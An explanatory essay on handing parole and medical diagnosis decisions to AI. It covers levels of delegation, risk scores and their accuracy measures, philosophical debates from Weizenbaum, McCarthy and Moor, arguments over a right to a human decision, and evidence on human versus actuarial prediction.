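# Delegating parole and medical diagnosis decisions to AI: competence, accountability and control

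## What does it mean to let a machine decide on parole or a diagnosis?

Parole boards and doctors both judge individuals on incomplete evidence, and both have used formal scoring methods and computer programs for decades. Parole is supervised release from prison before the end of a sentence, usually granted by a board. A diagnosis is a judgement about what disease or condition, if any, accounts for a person's symptoms and test results. Delegation means giving a machine the power to make all or part of such a decision in place of the person or body that otherwise would. The machines range from a ten-point worksheet that a clerk can fill in by hand to large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text that can question a patient and propose diagnoses.

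### What boards and doctors decide

Prisoners become eligible for parole only after serving a minimum term set by their sentence, as the Vera Institute of Justice's *Parole 101* explains. In the 33 US states that keep discretionary parole for most sentences, a board then decides whether to release them. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) surveys 35 state systems for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration. Boards have between three members (Alabama) and 21 (California), and governors help appoint members in 34 of the 35 states. Two or three members often hear a case on behalf of the whole board. In Alabama, Georgia and Texas, applicants do not attend a hearing, and the board decides from their files.

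Part of the board's task is prediction. Wang found that in 24 of the 35 states, the law requires something like a reasonable probability that the applicant will live without breaking the law. But all 35 also require the board to weigh the seriousness of the original crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both, and six boards must consider whether release would "depreciate" or "diminish" the seriousness of the offence. Nothing that happens after release could show whether a board judged this last question correctly. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or reconvicted within a set period, so it bears only on the prediction.

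A diagnosis is mostly a claim about the present, and a biopsy, a further scan or the course of the illness will often show whether it was right. Doctors usually start with the patient's own account (the history), then examine the patient, run tests and narrow down the possible diseases. Screening is a related task in which people without symptoms are checked to find the few who need a full examination. Whether and how to treat the disease is a separate decision that also depends on the patient's wishes.

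### A scale of delegation

"Letting a machine decide" covers several arrangements, which differ in what a person must do to get a different result.

1. Advice. A person decides, and the machine's output is one consideration among others. The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013) describe the commission's risk score as an "aid" and let a clinical evaluation of the prisoner override it.
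2. Sorting of cases. The output determines which cases a person looks at first, or most closely. Software that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list works this way. The radiologist reads every scan in the end, though some patients wait longer.
3. A gate. The output bars some people from a human decision altogether, as in Louisiana, where, ProPublica reports, only prisoners with a low-risk rating qualify for parole.
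4. A decision open to override. The output takes effect unless a person steps in. In Hawaii, according to Wang, the board must parole an applicant whom a risk assessment rates as low-risk, unless the applicant meets certain criteria or the board can show good cause to refuse.
5. A decision with no override. The output takes effect and nobody has the authority, or the practical means, to reverse it.

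A human has the last word over both advice and a decision open to override, but if the human does nothing, the advice has no effect while the decision goes ahead. The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* bases its three levels of autonomous software on this difference, and none of them removes the override. At Level I, the software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a physician must act to put it into effect. At Level II, the software starts the process but gives an alert and a chance to override. At Level III, it starts the process and the physician must take the initiative to contest it. Under the 2026 wording in the association's *CPT Appendix S*, a Level III action still continues unless a physician or other qualified professional intervenes.

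One system can occupy different steps for different people. IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It recommends either referral to an eye care professional or rescreening in 12 months, according to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). After a positive result, a specialist examines the patient afresh, so for these patients the program only sorts. After a negative result, no specialist has to look at the photographs, and the result stands for a year unless the patient's own doctor objects. A gate also has more power over one outcome than the other, because it can refuse people but cannot release anyone; those who pass still face the board.

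Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026, *Man and Machine*) review risk tools in criminal courts and parole, and state that in practice AI does not replace human judgement and a human makes the final decision. This is true of the advisory tools that make up most of their evidence, but not of cases where a prisoner's score keeps him from ever reaching the parole board.

### Moor's two distinctions

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses of "decide" in answer to the objection that a machine never decides anything, whatever authority it has. In the narrow sense, to decide is just to arrive at a course of action, as someone does when picking a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out what the options are, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis.

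Moor rejected the objection that computers decide only in the narrow sense that a tossed coin does. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and rated each resulting position with a weighted formula. It adjusted the weights over many games, some of them against itself, and eventually beat a champion. The method was arithmetic, but Moor still counted it as deciding, since a person could in principle play the same way, only far more slowly. He also did not accept that deciding has to be conscious, because people choose their clothes and make complicated choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

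Someone could accept all this and still object that the people who use the computer really decide. Moor replied that this confuses the power to decide with the ability to decide. Power comes from being in the right position and having the authority. Only one person at a time has the power to make a US president's decisions, though many may have the ability. A machine can also have one without the other. Hawaii's law gives a low-risk rating its force, but only evidence can show whether the rating picks out the right people. A program that outperformed every doctor in a hospital would have no power to decide there until someone granted it.

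Moor would forbid computers only from choosing our basic goals and values. But he thought it mattered to call what they do in other matters "deciding", because a softer description hides the fact that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

### How a score, a classifier and a language model produce an answer

An actuarial instrument is a scoring tool with fixed factors and weights, which its designers derive from statistics or research on past cases. The U.S. Parole Commission's instrument is the Salient Factor Score, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores more favorable to the prisoner. A hypothetical prisoner committed a robbery at 24. He had two earlier convictions and had served one sentence of eight months, which ended a year and a half before the robbery. He was not on probation or parole at the time of the robbery.

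| Item | His record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | Two | 1 out of 3 |
| Prior commitments of more than 30 days | One | 1 out of 2 |
| Age at the offence, combined with prior commitments | 24, with one commitment | 2 out of 3 |
| At least three years free since the last commitment | No | 0 out of 1 |
| Not on probation or parole, in custody or an escapee at the time | Correct | 1 out of 1 |
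| Aged 41 or over at the offence | No | 0 out of 1 |
| Total | | 5 out of 10 |

The U.S. Parole Commission sorts totals into four bands: very good (8 to 10), good (6 or 7), fair (4 or 5) and poor (0 to 3). His five points put him in the fair band. An examiner then uses the band and the severity of the offence to look up the customary time before release in a grid, which assumes good conduct in prison. Ordinary robbery is Category Five of eight, and the range for someone in the fair band is 48 to 60 months. If he had committed the same robbery at 26, with the same record, he would have scored six, and the range would have been 36 to 48 months. The commission can go above or below the range where circumstances warrant. The four bands were still in the federal rules in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes them.

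In Moor's terms, this worksheet decides only in the narrow sense. People made the broader decisions years earlier, when they chose the items and the points, and some of those choices were ethical judgements. The researchers who built an early version left out some items that predicted well, such as arrests without a conviction, because using them against an individual seemed wrong. The State of Connecticut lists the advantages of the remaining items: they are objective, few, easy to score and impossible for offenders to manipulate.

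Many parole boards use one score to calculate another. The West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) assign one to three points for the severity of the offence, then add points based on the prisoner's total on the LS/CMI, a widely used risk questionnaire. A prisoner who scores 29 on the questionnaire gets three points, while one who scores 30 gets five.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most of the tools in use around the world rest on older statistics of this kind, although public debate tends to call them all "AI". The only advanced machine-learning system they could find in real use was at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) describes it. The method, a random forest, builds many decision trees from past cases, deliberately varying each one partly at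 random. Each tree runs a prisoner through a series of questions and ends at one of three forecasts: arrest for a violent crime, arrest for some other crime, or no arrest. The forecast with the most votes wins, though with three possible outcomes it might have less than half of them. Board members also saw a reliability rating, which drew on how the trees had voted.

An image classifier starts from pixels. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of calculations with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers feed it many photographs that specialists have graded, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the grades as closely as possible. Because the developers don't have to write down a rule for what a diseased retina looks like, there is no rule to read afterwards, as there is with the worksheet. In a clinic that uses IDx-DR, Lee (2018) reports,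 staff photograph the retina and upload the images to a cloud server, where the software returns one of its two results. Networks of this sort generally produce a number first, and a cut-off then turns it into "refer" or "rescreen".

An LLM that takes a patient's history generates its questions one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the conversation so far, and software picks one and adds it. The patient's reply joins the text and changes what comes next. After enough exchanges, the model produces a list of possible diagnoses, perhaps with advice on how urgently to seek care. This is much closer to deciding in the broad sense than adding up points is, because the system also selects which facts to collect instead of using a fixed list of inputs.

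The model is also harder to test. Two people with the same illness may describe it differently and get different questions, and the same person may get a different answer on a second attempt. If the model writes that appendicitis is 90% likely, it produced that figure in the same way as the rest of its text. Someone has to compare many such figures with what the patients turned out to have to find out whether they are reliable.

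### Measuring how good the answers are

Most systems produce a probability or a score, but most decisions are yes or no. A threshold turns the score into a decision by flagging everyone at or above it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat where to set it as a question of values that data alone cannot settle. In parole, a lower threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more who will not. The choice depends on how many people one is prepared to keep in prison unnecessarily to prevent one crime. In eye screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, so a low threshold is easier to defend.

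Once there is a threshold, one can count errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases, such as people who have the disease or are later rearrested, that the test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Moving the threshold generally raises one and lowers the other. Overall accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor substitute for these two measures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is useless even though it is right more than 95% of the time.

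Neither sensitivity nor specificity answers what a board or a patient most wants to know, which is how likely it is that a flagged person really is a case. That is the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the group:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

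Suppose that a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 10,000 people take it.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 4,000 |
| True cases with a flag | 90 | 3,600 |
| Non-cases | 9,900 | 6,000 |
| Non-cases with a flag | 990 | 600 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 1,080, about 8% | 3,600 of 4,200, about 86% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. When the condition is rare, there are so many non-cases that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are real cases, and more than nine flags in ten are false. Among the people the test clears, errors are more frequent when the condition is common. At the 1% base rate, the test misses 10 people out of the 8,920 it clears, roughly one in 900. At 40%, it misses 400 out of 5,800, or about one in 15. A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence of health in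 a clinic where many patients are already ill than in a screening programme.

Screening for an uncommon disease resembles the left-hand column. Parole can lie beyond the right-hand one. Berk reports that in Pennsylvania, 58% of those released after their first hearing were arrested for a new offence within two years. That figure covers only the people the board chose to release. Nobody can observe what the others would have done if released, so any count of a parole tool's errors is incomplete in a way that a count of a diagnostic test's errors need not be.

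Two other measures don't require a threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.7, if we repeatedly paired a random person who was rearrested with one who was not, the first would have the higher risk score in about 70 out of 100 pairs. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. Of the people to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a 30% risk, about 30% should have the outcome. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a programming error halved every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but people shown to a parole board as having a 20% risk would have a real rate of 40%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of criminal risk tools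 report calibration.

### A short history

Parole decisions used scoring long before they used computers. Berk dates risk assessment in American parole decisions to the 1920s and cites work the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. The federal parole authority adopted an actuarial score in 1972 and used it with explicit decision guidelines (Hoffman, 1983, *Screening for Risk*). Pennsylvania's corrections department began supplying data for the random forest in 2010.

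MYCIN, an early landmark in medical AI, was a 1970s program that advised hospital doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. Doctors often had to start treatment before the laboratory had identified the organism, and not all of them were specialists. MYCIN prompted them for test results, allergies, kidney and liver condition, and the site of the infection, then worked through more than 200 if-then rules to reach a recommendation. It could also display the reasoning behind a question or conclusion, so doctors could check it case by case. Moor reports that in a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. This figure measures agreement with specialists rather than how often patients were cured, and the specialists did not always agree with one another about the right therapy.

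After a clinical trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced on 11 April 2018 that it would allow the sale of IDx-DR for adults with diabetes. MYCIN only advised, whereas IDx-DR was the first device with US authorisation to give a screening decision without a clinician having to interpret the results, according to Healio's *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection* (2018). It diagnoses autonomously, but only for one disease, from one kind of photograph and with two possible answers. The American Medical Association published its scale of autonomy in 2022, and its coding panel has since revised the definitions.

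Late in the same year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone with a phone could ask an LLM about a symptom. Unlike all the earlier systems, LLMs were not built around one medical question. They have also made it easier for a program to decide medical questions without formal authority. Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot, reads that it is probably muscular and stays at home has let the program decide, although no regulator or doctor authorized it to.

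## Are there decisions a machine should never make, however good it is?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, even if the computers got them right. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) gave the work of judges and psychiatrists as examples. If he was right, no evidence of accuracy could justify handing over a parole decision, and perhaps some diagnoses too.

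### Weizenbaum's argument

In the central passage, which Moor quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that whatever intelligence a computer acquires must be "absolutely alien to any and all authentic human concerns." A computer might reach correct decisions in some cases, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He thought it obscene even to ask what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer.

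Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointed out that his book put no limit on how intelligent a machine could become. He argued that people learn what they know about human life by growing up among other people. A computer has to learn in some other way, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs." This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the one about "any and all" human concerns, because it doesn't rule out using a computer to identify bacteria.

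Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a calculation that someone could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in emotions and other factors that no calculation includes. On this view, a parole board is choosing when it releases someone early.

Weizenbaum also feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as objects. A surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, he wrote, but many surgeons end up seeing everyone as an object, including themselves. He thought that spreading this view of human beings would do too much harm to human culture even if the therapy "cured" people, and noted that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he also worried about deception, because a program that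 merely follows its instructions can appear sympathetic.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who led Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book the same year. Both men agreed that computers should not do jobs that nobody should do. Psychotherapy is not such a job, and by Weizenbaum's account McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist that cured people. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1976) complained that the book seemed to condemn any analysis of living things as systems of interacting parts. He wrote that this view would rule out medicine if taken literally, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally.

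McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, then attacked the premise about experience. People who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently from others yet develop surprisingly similar views of it, so learning about the world differently need not produce an alien understanding of it.

The example of deaf-blind people shows that understanding can survive the loss of two senses, but not that it is possible without a human life, because deaf-blind people grow up in families, feel pain and know that they will die. LLMs are a better counterexample than anything available in 1976, because they have no human life but learn from an enormous amount of what people have written about guilt, grief and forgiveness. A modern Weizenbaum and a modern McCarthy would disagree about whether reading about these things is enough to understand them.

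McCarthy denied that lobotomy cures anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. Similarly, when a program gives bad answers because someone put wrong assumptions into it, he blamed the assumptions rather than rationality. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and supported no existing candidate. But he asked whether trying to build one could be immoral, given medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects.

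A clinical trial might not detect the harm Weizenbaum feared, because it compares treated patients with untreated ones. If machine therapy changed how a whole society thought about people, the untreated patients would change too, and the trial would find no difference. Weizenbaum proposed no other way to detect the harm, and he presented it as a belief and a fear. That seems too little reason to withhold a treatment shown to help people, though it is a reason to study more than their symptoms.

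### Moor's answer

Moor thought that Weizenbaum had treated an empirical question as if logic could settle it. We find out how well a computer performs a given intellectual task by gathering evidence, and in 1979 there was not yet enough evidence for most tasks. He made the same complaint about optimists and other pessimists. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in the visible future", while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded in 1972 that significant further progress was extremely unlikely.

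Moor then considered the idea that a computer is an outsider to human affairs. Outsiders often lack information, but an informed outsider can be very competent. His examples were a physician who treats people from another culture, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection but stores a great deal of information about them. There may still be good reasons to refuse outsiders the power to decide.

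Moor argued that Weizenbaum's word "bases" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it gives. Internal likeness to a human is a poor test, because whether a program works like a human depends on how one describes the activity. A checkers program, for example, resembles a human player in looking ahead but differs in using a formula. A computer that exceeded human competence would also very likely work differently from a human, so requiring human workings would exclude most of the machines worth considering.

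Moor thought the way to test competence depends on the type of decision. Under **clear standards**, every decision, or series of decisions, is either correct or incorrect. Someone who keeps picking winning horses, for example, doesn't need to explain how. Under **fuzzy standards**, at least some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. We can't count how many of a professor's grades are correct, but we can read the reasons given for each. Moor put judicial and psychiatric decisions in the fuzzy group. He could imagine a computer that defended its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, and he saw no necessary truth that ruled this out.

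Competence alone does not settle who should decide, so Moor examined three rules that might limit computers, and rejected each as a general rule.

1. Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy making their own choices, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would make life worse. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatment suggestions saved many more lives than human decisions, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide.
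2. Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Some work is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.
3. Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Suppose that computers drove cars far more safely than people do, and that accidents soared whenever people took over. It could then be right to prevent people from taking over.

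Moor thought the only decisions computers should never make are those about our basic goals and values *and the priorities among them*. People use these to evaluate every other decision, so if a computer chose them, people would have nothing left with which to evaluate its choice.

Moor's reply is effective against the claim that a computer's grounds must always be unacceptable, but less effective against the claim that some decisions need a human whatever the grounds are. Moor wanted to judge computer decisions by whether they promote our values, but one of those values might be that only another human should judge a person's character or guilt. A machine could not satisfy that value however competent it became. The disagreement would then be about whether people really hold this value and how much they would give up for it.

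### Parole mixes a forecast with a verdict

The forecast in a parole decision can be checked, at least for the people the board releases. Each of them is either reconvicted within three years or not, so a long enough record would show how good the forecaster is.

The standards for desert, or how much punishment a crime deserves, are fuzzy, so under Moor's scheme one would judge a machine by the reasons for its decision.

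This test was more informative for the programs Moor knew. MYCIN could display the rules that had produced its conclusion, but an LLM's stated reasons need not describe the calculation behind its answer. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits. The tool uses hearing transcripts and documents to produce its own analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling. The stated aim is to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

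An AI system could write a persuasive parole ruling even if the reasons it gave had nothing to do with its decision. Testing for this would mean changing the fact cited as decisive and seeing whether the decision changes. A parole board member's stated reasons may not be the real ones either, but we know much more about how people rationalise.

A bigger problem with letting a machine weigh desert is that many laws do not specify how much the seriousness of a crime should count against a low risk of reoffending. Whoever decides this in an individual case is setting priorities among basic values, which Moor would not let a computer do. People can instead decide it in advance. West Virginia's guidelines assign points for the severity of an offence, and Hawaii's legislature decided that a low-risk rating should usually mean release. A machine applying such a rule would not choose the priorities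 itself, but it would have to where the law requires only that release not "diminish" the seriousness of the crime.

A parole board may care about remorse because it predicts good behaviour, in which case a machine could in principle learn to detect it. Moor's informed outsider could have that skill too. But a board may also hear an apology on behalf of the community and decide whether to accept it. It's much less clear that a machine could accept an apology on anyone's behalf, unless the people concerned agreed to treat its output that way.

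Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes mercy in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) as an official's discretion to soften a consequence that the law would otherwise impose. He argues that mercy is a poor foundation for a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to it, and he notes that it is increasingly rare even in criminal justice. Both points seem correct, but neither shows that a state should set up its parole system so that no one can show mercy. A program could reduce the time served by everyone over 70 with a terminal illness, but anyone who met the criteria could then demand release, so this would be a lenient rule rather than mercy. It might be a good rule, but someone would still need discretion to handle unusual cases that no rule covers.

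### Diagnosis leads into the patient's values

Diagnosis fits Moor's scheme better. If a program reports damage to the retina, a specialist can examine the eye. Psychiatric diagnosis is an exception, since a biopsy or scan usually can't confirm it, and the reasons for it matter more. Some decisions in ordinary medicine are fuzzy too, such as the choice of therapy for some infections.

The difficulty comes in moving from diagnosis to treatment. Moor's example of the life-saving computer combines diagnosis with "suggestions for treatment", as if one track record could cover both. Suppose a man has a slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery would remove it but might leave him incontinent, while monitoring would spare him the operation but leave him worrying about the cancer. Two men with identical scans could reasonably choose differently. A program can estimate the probabilities more accurately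 than any doctor and still be unable to determine which option a patient would prefer without asking him.

An LLM can ask patients about their priorities, and it may have more time for the conversation than a doctor does. This is compatible with Moor's prohibition as long as the patient sets the priorities and the LLM works out what follows from them. Assuming that everyone wants to live as long as possible would violate the prohibition. Similar assumptions can enter earlier, when someone sets the threshold for a screening program. Human doctors make these assumptions too, which is a reason to ask the patient, whether a doctor or an LLM does it.

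### Original and derivative decisions

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) draws a different line, between *original* and *derivative* decisions, and would let computers make only derivative ones. An original decision takes independent thinking, as when a sport's governing body writes the rules. A derivative decision carries out an earlier original one, as when a referee applies those rules.

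Alrawashdeh's reason is responsibility. She imagines a young woman who arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A nurse follows the hospital's guidelines, which class the woman as low-risk, and she has a heart attack while waiting low in the queue. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are to blame. But if a computer had made the original decision, nobody would be to blame, because only a moral agent can wrong someone. Alrawashdeh thinks a computer could not be a moral agent unless it were conscious and felt pleasure and pain. The victim would have no wrongdoer to tell "you have wronged me", and Alrawashdeh thinks being able to say this matters for closure and for public recognition of the harm.

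Making the computer more accurate would not answer this objection. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze likewise argues that someone must be accountable for the errors of even the most accurate system. Goetze cites a 1979 IBM slide that barred computers from management decisions for this reason.

Alrawashdeh would let machines make many more decisions than Weizenbaum would, since she classes judges' decisions as derivative. Most diagnoses would also count as derivative. Parole is harder to classify. A board with a detailed guideline resembles the referee, but one told to consider whether release would "depreciate" the offence has to work out what that means, and she accepts that many decisions are mixed. Machine learning blurs the line further, because nobody writes the rule that a neural network uses to sort patients,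 whereas people wrote the nurse's guidelines. Someone did choose to train and install the network, and Alrawashdeh requires that a person be willing to take responsibility for what it does. It is unclear whether that willingness is enough when the person could not have stated the rule, a problem that does not arise in her hospital example.

### A right to a human decision

The positions so far concern what machines may do, but one can also ask whether the person subject to a decision is entitled to a human one. European data protection law already contains a form of this right, and Huq examines whether it is justified. He argues that because people design and train these systems, the right has real content only if it means human judgement *after* the machine has classified someone. He is mainly concerned with governments that use machine learning to give out benefits or impose burdens.

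He thinks accuracy does not justify the right. Even in a criminal trial, people have a right only to a process that keeps errors acceptably rare, not to a perfectly accurate decision, and he thinks machines will often make fewer errors than humans at tasks both can do. He concedes that a person might legitimately complain if a machine decided a question of "normative reasoning", but the objection would be to the method rather than to its accuracy. His argument about accuracy therefore applies to the forecast in a parole decision, but not to the judgment of what the prisoner deserves.

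Huq disputes the common objection that machine decisions threaten dignity, arguing that an appearance before a human can itself be humiliating. A powerful stranger goes through your faults, often quickly and in public, and may dislike you. An impersonal machine could be easier to bear. Human decisions are not obviously easier to understand either, since a defendant with no legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm. He suspects that the remaining objection is little more than "an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. Parole gives his argument some support. In states such as Texas, the board decides from files, so a human decision only means that strangers read them.

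But one could equally conclude that such states should let applicants attend a hearing. And a widespread preference may count for more than Huq allows. Shany (2023) found that advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights partly by broad political support, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. This describes how rights gain acceptance and doesn't prove that a given right is sound. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for humans may eventually become a demand for decisions by AI.

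The best argument for a right to a human decision comes from a case that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor had information that the machine lacked, and she needed a person she could give it to.

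Huq does not dismiss this, but he thinks one case can mislead. A reviewer who rescues Taylor will also overturn some correct results, and total errors may rise. He draws a comparison with the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm that bound judges until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

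The comparison shows less than Huq wants it to. It is a serious fault if a defendant's sentence depends more on which judge he gets, but sentences under the guidelines could have been consistently too harsh. Sentencing, too, has fuzzy standards, so there is no count of errors to show that the total went up.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a narrower individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. This would have helped Taylor without requiring a human to make every initial decision. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the existing right has failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity, but wants the law to protect human agency by other means.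 Huq's and Adam-Prassl's proposals could lead to very different parole systems, because a prisoner can get a well-calibrated risk score and still have no say in the decision.

### The cost of refusing a better decision-maker

If machines make better decisions than people, every prohibition on them harms someone. Suppose that 100 people in a screening programme have a disease, and that doctors would find 85 of them and a program 92, with equally many false alarms. Insisting on the doctors leaves seven more people undiagnosed. Suppose also that a parole board releases 500 prisoners, of whom 200 reoffend, and that a better forecaster could have released 600 with the same 200 reoffending. Keeping the board's method then keeps 100 more people in prison. The forecaster could instead have released 500 prisoners who committed fewer crimes, in which case keeping the board's method harms the victims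 of the additional crimes.

People do sometimes accept worse results to have humans make a decision instead of a machine. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents objected to it. The human decisions that replaced it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Someone who holds that machines should *never* make a certain decision has to say that no number of missed diagnoses or needless years in prison would change their mind, and few people would say this about reading a scan.

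Defenders of human judgement have some good replies. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. We also keep some human institutions without proving that they are the most accurate. Huq thinks the American right to a jury trial would probably prevent a machine from deciding whether a defendant is guilty, and accepts that this may reflect a widely shared moral intuition.

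The argument from cost also depends on there being some sense in which the machine is better. That sense is obvious for reading a retinal scan. But when the decision is whether someone has served long enough, "a more accurate machine" has no clear meaning until people agree on a standard, and agreeing on one is the hardest part of the decision. So the argument is strong for diagnosis and for forecasts of reoffending, but very weak for judging how much punishment someone deserves.

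It also matters who bears the risk of a worse decision. A competent adult who wants a human doctor to read her scan mostly risks her own health, like a patient who refuses treatment, so we can let her choose without deciding whether her preference is wise. But if a prisoner asks for a human in place of a risk score and the human is worse at forecasting, other people may become victims of crime. Prisoners would also have every reason to ask only when the score was bad. The human reviewers would then mostly see people whom the machine had rated as dangerous, so they could correct mistaken decisions to keep people in prison but not mistaken decisions to release them.

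## Do risk scores predict reoffending better than parole boards and judges?

Risk scores probably rank people by their chance of rearrest better than judges and parole boards do. The most careful studies of real decisions, on bail and on parole in New York, support this. The size of the advantage is uncertain because nobody can observe what prisoners who were denied parole would have done if released. The scores are also only moderately accurate.

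### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them the same way every time. His book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, covered some 20 studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against parole boards, since a hearing is mostly an interview.

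An average over so many tasks doesn't show how well a particular board forecasts, but research on judges suggests why formulas might predict better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe several studies in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but seem to have used very few. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Parole boards may rely on a single input. *Evaluation, diagnosis, and prediction in parole decision making* reports a pilot study of 250 applicants in Pennsylvania in which the board's final decision matched the interviewer's recommendation 98% of the time. These findings don't prove that judges and boards forecast badly, since simple rules can forecast well, but they do undercut the claim that judges and boards consider the whole person while a score uses only a few facts.

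### The Israeli parole rulings

The most famous evidence against human judgement in parole comes from Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, mostly on parole requests. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of rulings at the start of a session, but the rate fell to almost zero during the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals took less time than favourable rulings (5.2 minutes against 7.4), and their written verdicts were about half as long.

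Other researchers were suspicious of the drop because it was so large. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, the psychologist Daniel Lakens (2017) argued that it was too large for any psychological cause. If hunger affected people this much, he wrote, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45." Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculated that the drop was more than twice the size that psychologists conventionally call a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly repeated an experiment on mental depletion, the supposed cause of the drop, they found an effect close to zero.

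Two other critics, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, interviewed people who took part in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. In the critics' data, these prisoners won 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The original team replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer. But Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they did not report whether it became smaller.

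Glöckner also showed how an unbiased judge could produce a similar curve. He simulated one who takes cases in random order and ends the session when the next case looks too long to finish before the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The late positions therefore fill with refusals, and the postponed favourable case opens the next session. The judge only has to guess roughly how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Time management could therefore have caused the drop, but the simulation doesn't show that it did.

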